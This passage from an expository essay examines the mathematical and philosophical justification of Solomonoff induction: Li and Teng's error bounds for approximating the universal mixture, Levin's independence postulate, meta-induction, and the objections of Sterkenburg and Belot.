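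This lower bound concerns the worst approximation for each source. An error limit of 0.001 bits is too small to allow such a failure on every 20-bit source at once, and the theorem doesn't imply that a trained network would distribute its errors this way. Li and Teng developed and drafted all their proofs with AI tools, then checked and revised them. The arguments sketched here are short enough to check by hand.

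Li and Teng consider only sources in the mixture, but their construction can also make an approximation fail permanently on a source outside it. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, and an adversary always chooses the free bit to which normalised M gives the lower probability. Normalised M learns to predict the repeated bits, and the probability it assigns to the history at least halves with each free bit. Let ρ copy normalised M, except that on this one sequence it gives every repeated bit from the eleventh pair onwards a probability of 1/2. These changes add at most 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻¹² + …, or about 0.00098 bits, to η, which therefore stays below 0.001, but ρ never learns the pattern on this sequence. The guarantee for computable sub-patterns therefore doesn't carry over to approximations that are close only in this average sense.

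### Averages over many sources

If we average over sources according to their weights in the mixture, approximation adds almost no error. Li and Teng prove that ρ's average total squared error exceeds ξ's by at most η ln 2, or 0.0007 for η = 0.001. The mixture's prediction is the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. For any other prediction, the weighted mean squared distance to the sources' predictions equals their variance plus the squared distance to their average. The variance is the exact mixture's own error, and the squared distance to the average is the error that approximation adds.

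The example with 524 units of extra error fits within this limit, because a source with weight 2⁻²⁰ adds only 0.0005 to the average. Such an average mostly measures performance on simple sources. Li and Teng suggest that this may help explain why large language models do well on benchmarks overall but poorly on some rare tasks. Their theorems show that a low average error is compatible with large errors on rare sources, but do not establish that this is why language models fail on those tasks.

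The result also depends on how we measure error. Suppose there are only two possible sources: one outputs only ones and has weight 3/4, and the other outputs only zeros and has weight 1/4. The mixture first gives a 1 a probability of 75%, which minimises the average squared error. But a probability of 90% minimises the average squared Hellinger distance, so moving away from the mixture can reduce the average error under that measure.

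In practice, the sources that matter may have different weights from those used in training. If no source's new weight is more than C times its old one, the average total error under the new weights exceeds that of a mixture built for them by at most

ln 2 · (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

When C = 1, this is the bound for averages. If all the new weight is on a single source with an old weight of 2⁻²⁰, C is 2²⁰ and the bound is 941, somewhat tighter than the earlier bound of 1,170. For a family of sources that had a total weight of 1/1,000 in training, the bound is about 12 if η is again 0.001, however small the weights of its members. If we raise the family's share of the training data to 10% and train to the same accuracy, the bound falls to 2.6.

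The same formula shows that the choice of universal machine can matter more for an approximation than for an exact mixture. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, the weights can differ by a factor of up to 4^c. For an exact mixture, a difference of 10 bits adds about 10 bits to the bound on log loss for a given source. But for an approximation, C can be as large as 4¹⁰, or 2²⁰, which brings the bound back to 941. This strengthens Neth's point that someone who relies on approximations cannot dismiss the choice of machine.

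### Learning from a finite sample

A real network learns from a limited number of training sequences. Li and Teng fix the length n of the sequences, draw m of them from the mixture, and choose a predictor ρ with nearly the lowest log loss on this sample. Two errors remain however large m is: the available predictors may not include the mixture, and training may not find the best of them. The probability that ρ's divergence from the mixture exceeds the sum of these errors by any fixed amount falls exponentially as m grows.

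The expected divergence can nevertheless be infinite. Suppose the data are single flips of a fair coin, and we must choose between a predictor that is certain of a 0 and one that gives a 1 probability 1/4. With ten training flips, there is a 1/1,024 chance that all land 0 and we choose the first predictor, which has infinite log loss as soon as a 1 appears. Squared errors cannot become infinite in this way, and for them Li and Teng bound the expected excess, averaged over sources, by the sum of the two errors above plus a term of the form C · n · e^(−cm), where C and c depend on the mixture and on n.

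The exponential bound can fall very slowly, because in the proof c is proportional to the square of the probability of the rarest possible training sequence. If the mixture gives every 100-bit string positive probability, the rarest has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bound starts to fall only after about 10⁶⁰ training sequences. A better proof might tighten the bound. It also covers only test sequences of the same length as the training sequences, so it does not explain why the LSTMs also worked on sequences four times as long.

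Li and Teng propose two ways to protect rare sources. If the training data are sorted into categories, the first limits the error in each category separately, so the penalty no longer grows as a category becomes rarer. The second minimises the average of the squared total log loss, which gives more weight to large losses on rare sequences. The term η/w then becomes √(η/w), or 32 instead of 1,050 in the example with K = 20. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because η now measures the excess in squared loss. The new bound also includes a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

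## Do these results justify the method if nature may not be computable?

There are two ways to defend relying on M. One is to argue that M is reliable, meaning that it will predict well, because a computable process produces the data. The other is to argue that M is optimal, meaning that it does nearly as well as any method a person could use, whatever the data are like. The second argument replaces the first's premise about the world with a premise about which methods people can use.

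### Is nature computable?

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a program can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the stronger claim that nature itself is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter defend a view close to this. They argue that precise laws govern the physical world, that every physical system we know of is computable, and that the infinite objects behind non-computability in mathematics rarely matter in a finite universe. The laws may involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.

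Observation cannot settle whether nature is computable, because every finite record can be printed by a program that contains a copy of it. Physicists who measure a constant to twelve digits cannot tell from those digits whether any program prints the rest. Sterkenburg calls the physical thesis hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's quip of 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature does not share the statistician's computability limits.

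The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 2000 that every prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and that nothing justifies those assumptions absolutely. On this view computability is still an assumption, though a very weak one. Similarly, the "no free lunch" theorems show that if all possible data sets are equally likely, every learning method does equally well on average, just as every guesser is right about half the time on fair coin flips. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that it is absurd to treat all data sets as equally likely in our world, which is full of structure. As an example, they mention how well programs that look for repeating shapes can compress pictures of natural scenery. This is good evidence that the world has been structured so far, but concluding that it will stay structured is itself an induction. It therefore can't answer David Hume's eighteenth-century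 objection that every defence of induction from experience is circular.

### Levin's independence postulate

Levin, in *Forbidden Information*, proposes a postulate that, unlike the Church–Turing thesis, has consequences for finite records. It uses the mutual information of two sequences,

I(X : Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y),

which is the number of bits saved by describing them together. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines X, and k bits of instructions are enough to locate Y in the physical world. The postulate is that I(X : Y) < n + k + c, where c is a small constant. Each sequence can be far more complex than this limit. A long list of recorded coin flips is very complex, for example, but shares almost no information with any sequence that has a short definition.

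Suppose someone claims to have a machine that displays the first million digits of Chaitin's Ω. Let the definition of these digits take 500 bits and the directions to the machine another 500. If X and Y are both this string of digits, their mutual information is the string's complexity, which is about a million bits. The postulate's limit is 1,000 + c bits, so it rules the machine out. *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) generalises this calculation and shows that the directions to the first m digits of Ω would have to be nearly m bits long. The postulate allows a machine that displays the first million bits of the halting sequence, because those bits have a complexity of only a few dozen bits plus a constant.

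The same calculation limits M's log loss. If a physical sequence has an n-bit definition, its complexity is below n + k + c, and M's log loss exceeds a sequence's complexity by at most a constant. The postulate therefore excludes the worst deterministic sources in the theory, including Ω and the sequence built against M. Both have short definitions, but M's log loss on them is about one bit per symbol. However, the postulate does not imply that a computable measure produces the data. V'yugin's machine needs only a program and coin flips, so the postulate allows it, and its output is usually not random with respect to any computable measure.

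Levin supports the postulate with theorems about the conservation of information. A computation can't increase a string's information about a fixed target by more than a constant, and random coin flips add k bits with a probability of only about 2^(−k). Scientists explain complicated processes by simpler ones, and the explanations combine deterministic and random steps. A process that supplied unlimited information about Ω would therefore have to rest on something elementary and unexplained. Levin concedes that nobody can rule this out. He compares the postulate to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat, which also can't be proved but has proven arguments in its favour.

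The postulate applies to people as well as machines. Kurt Gödel hoped that mathematicians could settle every question of arithmetic by recognising new axioms, although no program can. Levin proves that a complete and consistent extension of Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms of arithmetic, would contain nearly all the information in the opening digits of a number like Ω. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) concludes from this that no physical process can produce such an extension if the postulate is true. In that case, mathematical insight could not give a human forecaster an unlimited advantage over M on the digits of Ω.

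### From Reichenbach to meta-induction

In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction reliable, and tried to show instead that it succeeds if any method does. His "straight rule" takes the frequency observed so far as an estimate of the long-run frequency. If the frequency has a limit, the estimates converge to it by definition, and if it has none, no method could have found one. But infinitely many other rules converge to the same limit, such as one that estimates 90% for the first billion observations and follows the straight rule afterwards. Finding the limit may also be of little use. On the sequence 010101…, the straight rule converges to 1/2, while anyone who notices the pattern can predict every bit.

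In his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*, Gerhard Schurz defends meta-induction, which gives more weight to the available prediction methods that have predicted well so far. The theory of expert advice limits how far this strategy can fall behind the best of those methods. With ten methods and 10,000 yes-or-no questions, exponential weighting makes on average at most 107 more wrong guesses than the best method, even if one of the ten belongs to a clairvoyant. Schurz adds that ordinary scientific induction has the best record so far, so a meta-inductivist should now rely on it. He does not consider this circular, because the guarantee holds whether or not the future resembles the past. But the guarantee is only relative to the available methods, so if all ten predict badly, meta-induction does too.

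M's regret bound seems to extend this defence from ten methods to every computable one. Aram (2022), in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, asked on a mailing list for a version of the theory that does not mention probabilities. Hutter pointed to prediction with expert advice, which restricts the predictors and assumes nothing about the data. Schervish's quip is no objection to this defence, because the defence requires the methods people can use to be computable but does not require nature to be.

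### The winner is not a contestant

Sterkenburg's objection begins with that proviso. Suppose the methods people can use are exactly the computable predictors. A mixture of all of them has constant regret against each one, so it seems to be the best method. But by Putnam's diagonal argument the mixture is not computable, so the restriction that made the defence plausible also excludes the method being defended.

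Semimeasures do not solve this, even though M belongs to the class that it mixes. M's weights are lower semicomputable, but its predictions are not, and a method has to make predictions. To admit them, we would have to admit limit-computable predictors in general, and the diagonal argument applies again at that level and at every higher one.

Even if nature is not computable, M is optimal among predictors derived from lower semicomputable semimeasures. Sterkenburg sees no reason to think that these are the methods people can use. One could defend M as the best compromise, since it is almost computable and competes with slightly more than the computable predictors. He replies that one could as easily say it fails to be either computable or universal. If both are required, the right conclusion is that no universal method exists.

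Schurz's own version avoids the objection because its claim is smaller. A mixture of ten computable methods is computable, so a person can run it and add an eleventh method if someone invents one. Adding methods this way never produces a method that competes with all the others.

### Can an unreachable ideal still guide us?

The best reply to Sterkenburg is that a standard nobody can meet may still help us judge the methods we have. Rathmanner and Hutter compare M to perfect chess, which would require searching every possible continuation of the game. No computer will ever complete this search, but programs that search a small part of the continuations beat world champions. They also mention quantum electrodynamics, which in principle predicts all of chemistry but which chemists use only through approximations. They argue that in practice it makes little difference whether an ideal is non-computable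 or would take far too much computation.

Sterkenburg answers that the theory gives too little guidance on how to approximate M, an objection that does not depend on M being unreachable. Unlike chess, which has one set of rules, M has infinitely many versions, and the theory justifies them all equally by their convergence on computable sources. It doesn't identify which approximations will predict better in the short term, and every computable approximation loses the universal convergence that made M attractive. The only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg suspects that someone who argues for a particular universal machine is really arguing for particular assumptions about the data, and would do better to examine those assumptions openly.

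The reply also overstates M's role in ranking predictors. We can rank two predictors on a given record by comparing their log losses directly, and subtracting M's loss from both leaves the order unchanged. M could affect the ranking only by supplying weights for data we have not yet seen, and these weights depend on the machine. If we fix a machine for independent reasons, M does provide a definite standard, but much of the justification then comes from those reasons.

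Requiring Bayesian learners to be computable limits them in other ways. Gordon Belot argues in *Mechanical Turkeys* (2024) that computable Bayesian learners can imitate powerful learners of other kinds. When they do, he argues, they cannot in general become highly confident of their predictions, however much data they see, or use priors that include everything relevant they know.

### Belot's topological objection

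Belot also criticizes the theorems that guarantee a Bayesian forecaster success with probability 1. The probability in these theorems comes from the forecaster's own prior, or from a source that the prior takes into account. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) points out that a Bayesian whose prior excludes the truth still gives probability zero to data on which the posterior fails to converge to the truth. Belot therefore measures success without relying on anyone's prior.

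The measure comes from topology and can be explained with a game. Two players build an infinite binary sequence by taking turns to add a finite string of any length. The second player wins if the result lies outside a given set. If the second player can always win, the set is called meagre, and mathematicians treat its members as rare and all other sequences as typical. A meagre set can still have probability 1. For example, the frequency of ones in a sequence of fair coin flips tends to 1/2 with probability 1, but the second player can always prevent this by adding enough ones on each turn to bring the frequency to at least 90%. If the first 1,000 bits are all zeros, this takes 9,000 ones.

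*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) uses this game to prove that every forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences, even though every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated. On each turn, the second player contradicts every forecast, as the adversary in Dawid's argument does, until the average error is at least 1/4 among either the forecasts below 1/2 or the rest. Because this happens on every turn, at least one of the two averages does not converge to zero. Like Dawid's argument, the proof covers normalised M.

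Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, extends the result to other kinds of success. Suppose a method must guess each bit and make only finitely many mistakes. After any finite string, the method's guesses determine one infinite continuation, and the method succeeds only on sequences of this form. There are countably many finite strings, so it succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. If mistakes only have to become rare, the method can succeed on uncountably many sequences, but they still form a meagre set. The probabilistic sources that a forecaster can learn also form a meagre set, even if the forecasts only have to converge on average. M therefore succeeds only on a meagre set of sources, even though that set includes almost every coin and all stationary sources. Belot also proves that every method fails somewhere that a rival succeeds.

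In a third paper, "Bayesian orgulity" (2013), Belot asks whether a Bayesian can learn whether a sequence is eventually all zeros. *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando, 2024) sets out the argument. Belot calls a prior open-minded about this hypothesis if, after any data, some further data would raise the hypothesis's probability to at least 1/2 and other data would lower it below 1/2. Normalised M is open-minded in this sense, because a long run of zeros makes the hypothesis probable and a long alternating pattern makes it improbable. The second player can therefore push the probability up and down forever, and on typical sequences it never converges to the truth. Belot concludes that Bayesian rationality requires a kind of arrogance, since the agent must be certain of succeeding where failure is typical.

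Bayesians have several replies. Brian Skyrms had already argued in 1984 that it makes no sense to ask agents why they believe they are not in a set of probability zero, because that probability is their degree of belief. Simon Huttegger objects that topology is a theory of closeness and limits, not of rational belief, so a meagre set need not be improbable. The coin example supports him, because if we should expect topologically typical sequences, we should expect the frequency of heads to swing back and forth forever.

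Other replies change the theory. Brian Weatherson represents an agent's beliefs with a set of priors instead of one. Adam Elga, and later Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, drop countable additivity, the rule that for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, an agent can give its own failure a positive probability. Work on this question continues, for example in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026).

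Zaffora Blando keeps the standard theory and asks when Belot's objection applies. If finite data can determine a quantity to any accuracy, and the prior gives every finite string positive probability, the agent's estimates converge on every sequence. One such quantity is the number whose binary digits form the sequence, since the first n digits determine it to within 2⁻ⁿ. By contrast, no finite data can settle whether a sequence ends in zeros forever. A fair-coin prior still gives the right answer on typical sequences, because it assigns this hypothesis probability zero and no data can change that. The topological standard therefore favours a closed-minded agent in this case, which makes the standard less convincing as a test of rationality. But Zaffora Blando's convergence result concerns a single fixed quantity, so it doesn't apply to Belot's result about calibration, which involves a new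 forecast at every step.

### What a justification has to do

The theorems on each side are compatible, so the remaining mathematical questions are about their scope, such as what a Bayesian can answer on typical sequences. Levin's postulate and the physical Church–Turing thesis are claims about the world, so no theorem can decide whether either is true.

The other disagreements concern what a justification must do. If it must show that predictions will succeed, Howson is right that it needs a premise about the world, and Solomonoff's theorem shows how weak that premise can be. If it need only show that no rival does much better, M's regret bound is enough for anyone who accepts an ideal that people cannot use. Sterkenburg does not accept such an ideal as a method, so a better bound would not change his mind. Belot and his critics disagree about whether an agent's confidence must meet a standard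 outside its own prior, and if so, why that standard should be topological.
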